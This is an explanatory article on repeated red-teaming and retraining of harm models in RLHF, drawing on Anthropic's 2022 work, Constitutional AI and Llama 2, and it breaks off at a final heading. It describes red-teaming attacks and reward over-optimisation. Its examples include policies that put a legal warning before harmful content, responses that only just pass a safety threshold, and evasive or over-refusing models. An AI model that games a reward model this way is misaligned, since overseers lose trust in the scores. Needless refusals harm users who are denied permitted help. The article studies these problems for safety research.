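# Repeated Red-Teaming and Retraining of Harm Models in Safety-Tuned Language Models

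## How a round of red-teaming and retraining works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. A developer starts with a model that can follow requests, then collects human preferences between answers and trains a reward model to predict them, and finally adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. When the purpose is safety, many of the judgements come from red-teaming, in which people or another model try to make the language model produce harmful output and labellers record how bad the results are.

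In one round, developers sample responses from the latest model, label them, retrain the scoring models on the labels, and train the language model again. Some developers stop after one round, while others repeat the process, each time starting from the newest model's outputs. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. For text, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024).

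### Following one request through the loop

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The policy writes two responses, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B does what the user asked and is fuller and better organised. Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or harmful. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the pair twice, once for helpfulness, where B wins, and once for harmlessness, where A wins.

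Other teams collect labels differently. In *Llama 2* (2023), annotators for Meta's chat model wrote their own prompts, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and noted how strongly they preferred their choice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), red-teamers held live conversations with Anthropic's assistant and at each turn picked the *more* harmful of two responses, from which the conversation continued. All of these procedures produce preference data, which consist of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose.

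A second neural network, the harm model, learns from many such pairs to give any response a harm score. The policy then trains against that score and a helpfulness score over thousands of prompts. If training works, the policy answers the serial-killer request with something like A nearly every time. Red-teamers attack this new policy in the next round.

### From a choice between two responses to a score

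People supply choices and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert derives it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *s* turns that share into a function of the difference in scores. For harm, with B and A as the two responses:

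$$P(B \text{ is more harmful than } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Suppose the harm model gives B a score of 1.4 and A a score of −0.6. The difference is 2, and the formula turns it into a probability of about 0.88 that a labeller will call B the more harmful. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

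$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{the choice the labeller made})$$

If the labeller did pick B, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the scores had been reversed, the model would have given the labeller's choice a probability of only 0.12, and the loss would have been 2.13. The correction to the difference in scores equals one minus the probability given to the labeller's choice, so it is about seven times as large when the scores are reversed. A pair that the harm model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore teaches it very little, while a harmful response with a safe-looking score gives one of the most instructive pairs a red-teamer can find.

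Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone don't fix a zero point. The harm model can learn from them that B is worse than A, but not whether A is acceptable. Dai and colleagues' harm model, which they call a cost model, uses the separate safe-or-harmful labels to put zero at the border between safe and harmful. Higher scores mean worse in their model, but the direction of the scale is a convention, and in Llama 2's safety reward model a higher score means safer. *Llama 2* also changes the loss to require a wider gap in scores where the annotator's preference was strong. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this refinement in Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

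A harm model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Meta started its scoring models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored. According to *Llama 2*, a mismatch in knowledge could lead a scoring model to favour invented facts.

### Why harm often gets a model of its own

The reward model scores how good a response is, which usually means how helpful, and the harm model scores how harmful it is. On the serial-killer request, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. If a team asks labellers for one overall preference, each labeller has to decide alone how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues asked about them separately, partly because crowdworkers found the combined question confusing. Separate questions also allow separate instructions. Meta told only its safety annotators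 to concentrate on adversarial prompts.

Researchers have also measured this conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and that one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons. *Llama 2* reports a weaker and less even effect. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety reward model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. By these numbers, using separate models did more to protect helpfulness from the safety data than to protect safety from the helpfulness data.

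Developers can also train a single model on both helpfulness and harm data. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic and found that larger models handled the mixture better. Developers who use two models have to combine their scores when training the policy. Llama 2 used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for responses scored as unsafe, and the helpfulness score for the rest, while Safe RLHF maximised reward under a limit on expected cost. The policy has to be rewarded for helpfulness too, because the easiest way for it to get a perfect harm score is to refuse everything. A policy that learns this will also refuse acceptable requests, which is called false refusal.

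### Two ways to train a policy on scores

In rejection sampling, the policy generates many responses to each prompt (typically 10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), and the scoring model selects the best one. The developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses, as if a person had written them as example answers. If nine of ten responses to the serial-killer request comply and the scoring model rates the one refusal highest, only the refusal goes into the training set.

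Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works in smaller steps. The policy writes one response to a prompt, and the scoring model scores it. An update then makes that response somewhat more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much a single update can change the policy. The updated policy writes the next response, so each update can build on the previous ones, whereas rejection sampling draws its whole batch from the starting policy. *Llama 2* describes this as a difference of depth versus breadth, and adds that the difference shrinks once a team repeats rejection sampling over several rounds.

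With either method the policy has only the score to go by. No human label reaches it directly. Developers who use PPO therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{score} - \beta \, \log\frac{\text{probability of the response under the current policy}}{\text{probability under the starting model}}$$

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A response that has become 20 times as likely has a logarithm of about 3, so it loses 0.03 points with the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller models. The penalty is meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. *Llama 2* reports that it makes training more stable and reduces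 the number of responses that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly.

The penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point, but it does not make the scoring model more accurate, and its effect can be small. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. Their divergence mostly stayed below 100, so the deduction was usually less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 moves a preference from 50% to only 52.5%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true one. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the learned score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

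### Why developers repeat the loop

Suppose that during training the policy happens to produce a response that opens with A's legal warning and then supplies B's content. In the harm model's training pairs, a legal warning always came with a refusal, so the harm model may well give this response a low harm score. If it does, policy training makes such responses more common, and the average harm score falls even though the policy has become more harmful.

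Over-optimisation occurs when training against a learned score keeps raising that score while true quality stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training one preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the model used in training was distinctly higher. If anything, the test understates the problem, because errors common to both halves of the data would not show up as a disagreement.

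A harm model is accurate on the kind of output it was trained on, but training the policy changes that output. Part of the problem is a shortage of data. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how a model fitted to limited feedback assigns wrong values to inputs it has not seen. But *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data from the old policy would not solve the problem. The paper argues that no reward model can reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting one involves a trade-off over which outputs it gets wrong. The best fit concentrates its errors on outputs the old policy rarely produces. The new policy may produce those outputs more often, and a different set of weights would then fit its outputs better.

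A third result, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), is that the true gain from training grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further drift adds no true gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers, fit the law closely. The theorem assumes that the pairs were chosen before anyone knew which responses were good, so it does not cover fresh pairs from the trained policy. It does suggest that collecting more labels on old outputs is a poor way to improve the policy further.

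Drift does not always ruin a scoring model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 steps of training, on answers the reward had never been calibrated on. But the run was short, the model was small, and the questions had an answer key. Harm has no answer key, so a safety team has to pay people to check the scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for responses with unusually high reward and weak independent support, and testing a policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

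The remedy in repeated rounds is on-policy data, meaning labelled responses from the current policy rather than an earlier or different model. *Llama 2* calls for collecting new preferences on the latest model before each of its rounds of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy can otherwise degrade quickly. Lambert agrees that on-policy data matters for RLHF, but notes that practitioners use the term loosely for data from the same family of models, and that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

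### What a round can refresh

Rounds can add quite different amounts of new information. A team may write new prompts, which test the policy on requests nobody had tried. It may keep the prompts and label the new policy's responses to them, which would catch the legal warning with B's content attached. Or it may only refit the harm model's weights to labels it already has.

The reward model can be refitted without new labels or samples. Ackermann and colleagues do this by weighting each old pair by how much more probable its two responses are under the current policy than under the original one, so pairs that resemble the current policy's outputs count for more. In their summarisation and chatbot tests, this produced better policies than standard RLHF. However, the method only reweights pairs that were already labelled, so it cannot supply missing examples, such as a harmful answer preceded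 by a legal warning.

New labels on old prompts become less useful after a successful round, because both responses to the serial-killer request will probably be refusals, and comparing two refusals reveals little about harm. Dai and colleagues found that their model soon handled most of the safety prompts from public datasets, so from the second round on, researchers attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that worked.

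| Work | Prompts | Responses and labels | Weights of the scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Old | Old | Refitted |
| Bai and colleagues, weekly phase | No new red-team prompts from people | New for helpfulness, none for harm | Retrained |
| *Llama 2* | New, from annotators | New | Retrained |
| Dai and colleagues | New red-team prompts from round two | New | Retrained |

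After the first round, a team must decide how to use data and models from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the loop as an algorithm and identifies three such decisions. The reward model can train on only the latest labels, all labels so far, or a sample of constant size from every round. The policy can train against the newest reward model or a combination of all of them. It can start each round from where it left off, from the original model, or from a point in between. Starting from the original model throws away earlier computation, while continuing from the previous round risks keeping bad behavior that later training cannot remove.

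How to read a round's results also depends on what the round refreshes. The usual measure is the violation rate, the share of responses to a given set of prompts that evaluators judge harmful. This rate can fall on a fixed set of prompts because the policy has learned those prompts, and it can stay flat while the policy improves if red-teamers keep making the prompts harder.

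## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: weekly retraining without new harm labels

Anthropic retrained its 2022 assistant about once a week for roughly five weeks, in a procedure that Bai and colleagues call "iterated online RLHF". Each week, crowdworkers chatted with the team's best current policies and chose between pairs of responses. The team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new preference models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those models. The preference model served as both reward model and harm model because it learned from both helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons.

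The team retrained its models from scratch each week, whereas "online" training normally means that one model keeps learning as data arrives. A flaw in one week's policy could therefore carry over to the next only through the data.

Anthropic repeated the process because the preference model became less reliable at high scores. When both responses in a pair scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores lie close together, and the training data contained few of them. New labels can fix only the shortage of data. A policy trained to raise the score produces mostly high-scoring responses, so comparing its outputs adds labels in the score range that had the fewest.

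Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which could narrow the data collected with it. The team partly countered this by deploying several policies at once, from different weeks and different points in training. Some workers could also edit a response, and the team recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

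### Where the harm labels stop

The team divided its comparisons into three datasets according to the model that wrote the responses. The first used a 52-billion-parameter language model, the only one the team had at the start, trained with context distillation to behave as if a prompt full of good example conversations always came before its input. For the second, an early preference model picked the best of several responses, usually 16, from a context-distilled model. The third and last used responses from the weekly RLHF policies.

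| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several samples from a context-distilled model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Weekly RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

The weekly rounds therefore added only helpfulness labels. Every harm label is for responses from a context-distilled model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's notes on the published data mention harmlessness comparisons from the base models only, so the release apparently excludes the 2,000 comparisons from rejection sampling.

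The old harm labels remained in the mixture each week, but their share of all comparisons fell from 31% before the online phase to 27% at the end. If a weekly policy had learned to put a legal warning in front of a harmful answer, the next preference model would have been trained without any red-teamer's label marking such a response as harmful. The helpfulness labels may have helped a little, because workers on that task were instructed to prefer a polite refusal when a request was highly inappropriate, and at one point the team suggested that they try requests that merely looked bad, such as making an angry email friendly.

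A team can give old harm labels extra weight in the loss. Bai and colleagues tried this on the data from before the online phase, and a weight of two or three gave higher average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness than equal weights did. The largest models were the least sensitive to the weight. But extra weight adds no examples of how the newest policy responds to attacks.

### Evidence that the weekly rounds helped

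The final preference model agreed with workers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base data, 70% from the rejection-sampling data and 67% from the online data. Bai and colleagues took the decline to mean that the responses had improved and become harder to rank, which made them optimistic about online training in the long run. This is plausible, but one preference model's results on three test sets don't show whether retraining made it more accurate. A direct test would evaluate preference models from consecutive weeks on the same new comparisons.

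Human judgements of the policies are better evidence. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policy to one trained without the weekly data. But the online policy also had the advantages of about 20% more data, a preference model with a context window twice as long, and PPO training that made four passes over each batch of samples instead of one.

To remove these differences, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness only, with identical settings. One policy's preference model learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, while the other's learned from the same number in total, about 15,000 from each of the three datasets. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one trained on mixed data.

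So the gain did not come from having more data. But rejection sampling supplied as much of the mixture as the weekly policies did, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The two runs also trained on different prompts, since each drew them partly from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues thought their workers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better whichever policy wrote the responses. No equivalent experiment was possible for harm, because there were no online harm labels.

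Even on helpfulness, the final preference model predicted a much larger gain for the policy it had trained than workers' choices showed. The team compared the two on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. A good part of the gap arose because the conversations in training differed from those in the tests. In training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the tests the competing models wrote every assistant turn themselves. Some of the rest may come from scoring errors like those the split-data test revealed.

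### Over-optimised harmlessness

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues compared the scores that a policy earned during training with the scores of the labelled responses. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's scores stayed within the usual range of the labelled data. On red-teaming prompts, they reached the upper tail of the labelled data, where there were few responses to learn from. The team concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness but still under-optimised for helpfulness, which makes a policy very difficult to red-team and not very useful.

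Harmlessness is probably easier to learn than helpfulness, since a model can score very well just by refusing. More harm labels of the same kind would not have helped much, because a model can hardly improve on a flat refusal if that counts as the least harmful response. The team wanted a model, which it called a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it.

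The labelling procedure made this hard to learn. Suppose a red-teamer asks how to become a serial killer, and the assistant offers one response that refuses and one that complies. The red-teamer picks the compliant response as the more harmful, and the conversation continues from it. The preference model learns from this pair that refusing was better, but the assistant has now agreed to help, and both of its next responses build on that. The red-teamer again picks the worse one. The data therefore contain many conversations that become steadily more harmful, and very few in which the assistant handles a bad request well for several turns. The team chose this design so that red-teamers could fully explore the model's weaknesses.

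### What the less harmful responses looked like

An outside audit shows how rare good answers were. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 responses that workers had implicitly marked as less harmful by picking the other one. They sorted these responses into three groups:

| Type of response | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
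| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Harmless only because the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or voices harmful opinions, but less badly than the alternative |

The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but modest labelling errors would not turn 12% into a majority. A harm model could learn from these pairs that nonsense is better than abuse and that mild abuse is better than severe abuse, but the pairs contain only occasional examples of a good refusal.

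Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older language models on the published data. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons without a separate preference model. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe prompts. A version also trained on the red-teaming data refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. The other two models showed the same pattern, refusing 16% and 26% of safe prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on both datasets refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

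This experiment probably exaggerates the damage to Anthropic's assistant. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned their models to imitate the preferred responses, including the nonsensical ones. Anthropic's policies didn't have to copy such responses, because PPO lets a policy find better responses than any in the data if the preference model scores them higher. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question could count as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

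### The fixes, tried and proposed

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. While training the final online policy, they checked whether it gave a higher probability to the better response in held-out comparisons. It did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons, which they attributed to the large share of helpfulness prompts. The audit suggests that the comparisons themselves may also be a reason. When the "better" response is a string of punctuation and the worse one is abuse, a good policy would write neither, so its preference between them means little.

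For future work, Anthropic's researchers proposed asking workers to choose the best response to a harmful request, so that the data would include good answers and conversations that recover. In early trials, however, workers occasionally found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful response. This often led to labelling errors, so better data of this kind would need clearer instructions.

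### Nearly 39,000 attacks on four kinds of model

A companion work tested how well the safety training held up. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. The targets came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and in four types:

- The plain model saw one example conversation, so that it would respond like an assistant.
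- The prompted model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, or had learned from them through context distillation.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 responses, and a preference model of the same size selected the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model trained against the same kind of preference model.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to models without telling them which model they had. The workers followed the same red-teaming procedure used for the assistant's training data, usually over one to four turns, and rated each attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. The researchers also ran a harmlessness preference model over each conversation and recorded the assistant's lowest score.

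On average, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. By their ratings, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, while the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced toxicity in earlier tests on fixed prompts. They suggest that live attacks are more adversarial than those fixed prompts.

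According to the preference model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched the rejection-sampling models. The other three model types showed no trend with size. These results held in a reanalysis that controlled for red-teamers' skill, the harmfulness of their stated aims, and their crowdwork platform.

The finding about size needs some caution because RLHF had trained these policies to raise this kind of score, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected such models to do well on it by design. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but those ratings are also noisy, since other raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The overlap between training and measurement probably doesn't explain the whole finding, because the rejection-sampling models also selected their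 responses by this kind of score and did not improve with size.

The rejection-sampling models were hard to attack, but not necessarily good at handling attacks. The researchers had the impression that these models were harmless largely because they were evasive, but reported no measurement of evasiveness. Always selecting the response with the lowest harm score is likely to favor evasion, since a vague answer will often score lowest.

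No model was always safe, and even the RLHF and rejection-sampling models produced some very harmful conversations. In one, an RLHF model kept helping with a harmful request, partly with invented information, before it refused. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Among the five most common types of attack, those involving non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler. The researchers also found some types of attack in-house that never appeared in the workers' data.

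### Whether attacks on RLHF models fed back into training

The number of attacks on each type of model shows what they were for:

| Type of model | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness preference model on comparisons from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which is why they collected so many more attacks on it. They used the 7,871 attacks on RLHF models to measure how well the training had worked. This is consistent with the online dataset, which has no red-teaming comparisons. In both accounts, people attacked the RLHF policies and labelled the results, but no preference model was trained on those labels.

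Anthropic's documented process for harm was a single pass. People attacked an early model, and Anthropic trained a preference model on their choices, then trained new policies against that preference model. Attacks on RLHF policies had already produced on-policy harm labels, which could have been used to start a second pass.

### Reusing the attacks with labels from a model

Later training may have reused some of the attacks. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 42,496 human-written prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming work, possibly including conversations with RLHF models, and 140,335 prompts written by a language model. A new policy generated two responses to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one of 16 written principles. This produced 182,831 harm comparisons, about four times as many as the earlier project had, without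 any human harm labels. People still provided the helpfulness labels.

The change was partly a response to the earlier assistant's evasiveness. *Constitutional AI* attributes this evasiveness mainly to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests, and mentions the instruction to pick the more harmful response as another possible cause. For the paper's tests, the team told workers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one when both were equally harmless.

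Under that instruction, the harmlessness rating of policies trained on the old human labels fell late in training. But a separate model, trained to predict red-teamers' 0-to-4 ratings, scored the same kind of policy as less and less harmful. The most likely explanation, which the researchers also suspect, is that the policy was becoming more evasive. An absolute harm score would not detect this, because an evasive answer does no harm.

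The policies trained on model-made labels were almost never evasive, and workers judged them more harmless than those trained on human harm labels. But too much training led to a new form of over-optimisation, in which the policies could become overly harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 when labelling. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, it became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its confidence to between 40% and 60%. After reading the outputs, they judged that these steps had helped, but they did not measure how often the stock phrases still appeared.

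## Llama 2: weekly label batches and five successive chat models

While developing Llama 2, Meta kept collecting harm labels on the outputs of its newer models and retrained its harm model on them, which Anthropic had not done in 2022. *Llama 2* describes 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, totaling more than 1.4 million across safety and helpfulness. Meta used these to train five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

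### From a batch of labels to a new version

Before the first of these versions, Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers. For safety, annotators thought up prompts that might provoke an unsafe response, then wrote the response the model should give. The model soon wrote safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so after a few thousand examples Meta switched entirely to comparisons.

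In safety comparisons, annotators picked the safest response, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had picked the most harmful one. Meta also told its annotators that a good answer to a bad request deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks, and then offers further information if possible. This resembles the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that Anthropic's researchers wanted but that their labels rarely contained. Meta revised these guidelines as it identified new risks.

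Meta sampled the two responses in each pair at different temperatures (temperature sets how random a model's word choices are). When a new version was ready, Meta used both it and its predecessor in the next stage of annotation. This made the responses more varied and let Meta compare the two versions, without extra annotation, on prompts that neither had been trained on. *Llama 2* does not report these comparisons, which would have been the most direct evidence of what each round achieved.

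Meta then retrained its reward models and used them to train the next version. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling, with answers from the 70-billion-parameter model and scores from the best reward model available then. After that, Meta also applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. It did rejection sampling only with the largest model and trained the smaller chat models on that model's answers, so this part of their training data was never on-policy.

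Meta trained each version from the base model, so only data carried over from one version to the next, as in Anthropic's weekly retraining. Meta collected 14 batches across the five versions, an average of nearly three per version, but *Llama 2* doesn't report which batches were used for each version or how many safety comparisons each batch contained.

### The reason for new labels, and the missing test

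Meta collected new labels before each version because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those it was trained on. *Llama 2* calls this "hyper-specialization", citing earlier research on text generation.

Meta could have measured this, because it set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Testing the reward model on each new set before and after retraining it on that batch would have shown how much accuracy the model had lost and how much the new labels restored. *Llama 2* instead pools the test sets and reports the accuracy of the final reward models, so it is unknown how the safety reward model's accuracy changed from version to version.

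The paper shows that reward models became more accurate as the weekly data accumulated, and that accuracy was still rising at the end. But more data would probably have had this effect even if the chat model's outputs had never changed.

Meta also checked for over-optimisation by scoring its chat models with a more general reward model, trained on public datasets, and comparing the results with those of its own reward models. It observed no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. That may be right, but there was no run with a frozen reward model for comparison. Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public datasets, so the check could have missed errors they shared with the general model.

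### Inside the safety reward model

Annotators also recorded whether the responses in each safety comparison were safe, which sorts the pairs into three bins. The final safety reward model agreed with annotators far more often in one of them than in the others:

| Responses in the pair | Share of safety data | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
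| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer response.

The table shows why the harm model agreed with annotators on only 64.5% of safety comparisons overall. In 82% of the pairs, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and the model ranked these pairs only somewhat better than chance. It was much better at telling a safe response from an unsafe one. But as a policy improves, more of its responses are safe, so the harm model more often has to compare two safe responses, where it was least accurate.

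The training mix partly addressed this weakness. Meta trained the model on all of its own safety comparisons and on Anthropic's published harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mix. The helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe, probably because annotators judge such pairs on other qualities, which helpfulness comparisons teach a model to recognise.

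Many of the "less harmful" responses in Anthropic's data were poor, but Meta noticed no ill effects from public data in general. Meta kept this public data because it might help the reward models generalise and make their weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit.

Comparisons alone do not show where a response becomes unsafe, so Meta added a term to the safety reward model's loss to train it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The model scores responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer. The extra term raised agreement on comparisons only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Harm models that rank pairs almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many unsafe responses they catch.

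### Which score the policy receives

For PPO, Meta chose between its two scores by the following rule, in which a tagged prompt is one that Meta had marked in advance as risky:

$$
R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged, or if } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Meta then converted the score from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the score balanced against the KL penalty.

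The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts that nobody had tagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it (a recall of 0.55).

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the response lists the steps. The safety reward model gave this response 0.21, a passing score, and the helpfulness model gave it 0.98. The policy receives 0.21 if the prompt is tagged and 0.98 if it is not, in which case training makes such answers more common.

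The 45% probably overstates the danger. Meta wrote its safety prompts to provoke unsafe responses and presumably tagged most prompts of that kind, in which case the safety score applies whatever its value. The threshold matters only for untagged prompts, where unsafe responses should be rarer. But nobody expected unsafe responses to those prompts, and *Llama 2* gives no recall for them.

A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90% of the unsafe test responses. It would also have flagged more safe ones, though the paper doesn't report how many. A safe response below the threshold receives a low safety score in place of its helpfulness score, so too many false alarms would make the policy overly cautious.

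The rule also creates a jump in reward. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while one scoring 0.16 can earn 0.98 if it is helpful enough. This gives the policy a strong incentive to write responses that only just pass. *Llama 2* doesn't examine whether the policy learned to do so.

On tagged prompts, by contrast, the helpfulness score doesn't count. In another example, a user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the model refuses. The refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, and on a tagged prompt the policy would receive 0.95. Any pressure to refuse constructively has to come from the safety reward model, and therefore from the guidelines its annotators followed.

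Meta used the same safety reward model to filter training examples made by context distillation. It generated these examples by placing an instruction to be safe before adversarial prompts. The instruction improved very bad answers but could make good ones vague, so Meta kept a new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the original.

### What red-teamers saw as the models changed

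Alongside the weekly annotation, Meta ran repeated red-teaming exercises over several months. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They worked in small teams, each focused on one risk category or attack type. Meta used the resulting conversations to fine-tune the chat model and to train on human feedback.

According to the red-teamers, early models tended to give unsafe content without comment. Slightly later models often wrote that the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway. The latest models had largely stopped doing this. Early models were also easy to distract with a creative-writing task or a request framed in positive language.

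So red-teamers did observe responses that open with a warning and then supply the harmful content. The harm model may have rated these responses as too safe because of the warning, or the chat model may have learned the standard opening of a refusal before it learned to stop there. The red-teamers' account does not show which explanation is correct. It also gives no frequencies and does not identify which of the five versions behaved in which way.

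For each new candidate model, Meta measured what share of the prompts that had produced violations in earlier exercises the model now handled safely. The average was 90%.

This is good evidence that Meta fixed most of the failures it knew about, but two things weaken it somewhat. Meta had trained on data from the same exercises, so a new model may have learned those particular prompts without becoming safer in general. Chance may also explain part of the improvement, since some prompts that had succeeded once would have failed on a second attempt against the old model. *Llama 2* does not report rerunning the prompts on the old model, which would have shown how many.

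The better measure for new attacks is the number of violating prompts a red-teamer finds per hour, which fell over several rounds for Meta's 7-billion-parameter model.

### Who judged the improvement

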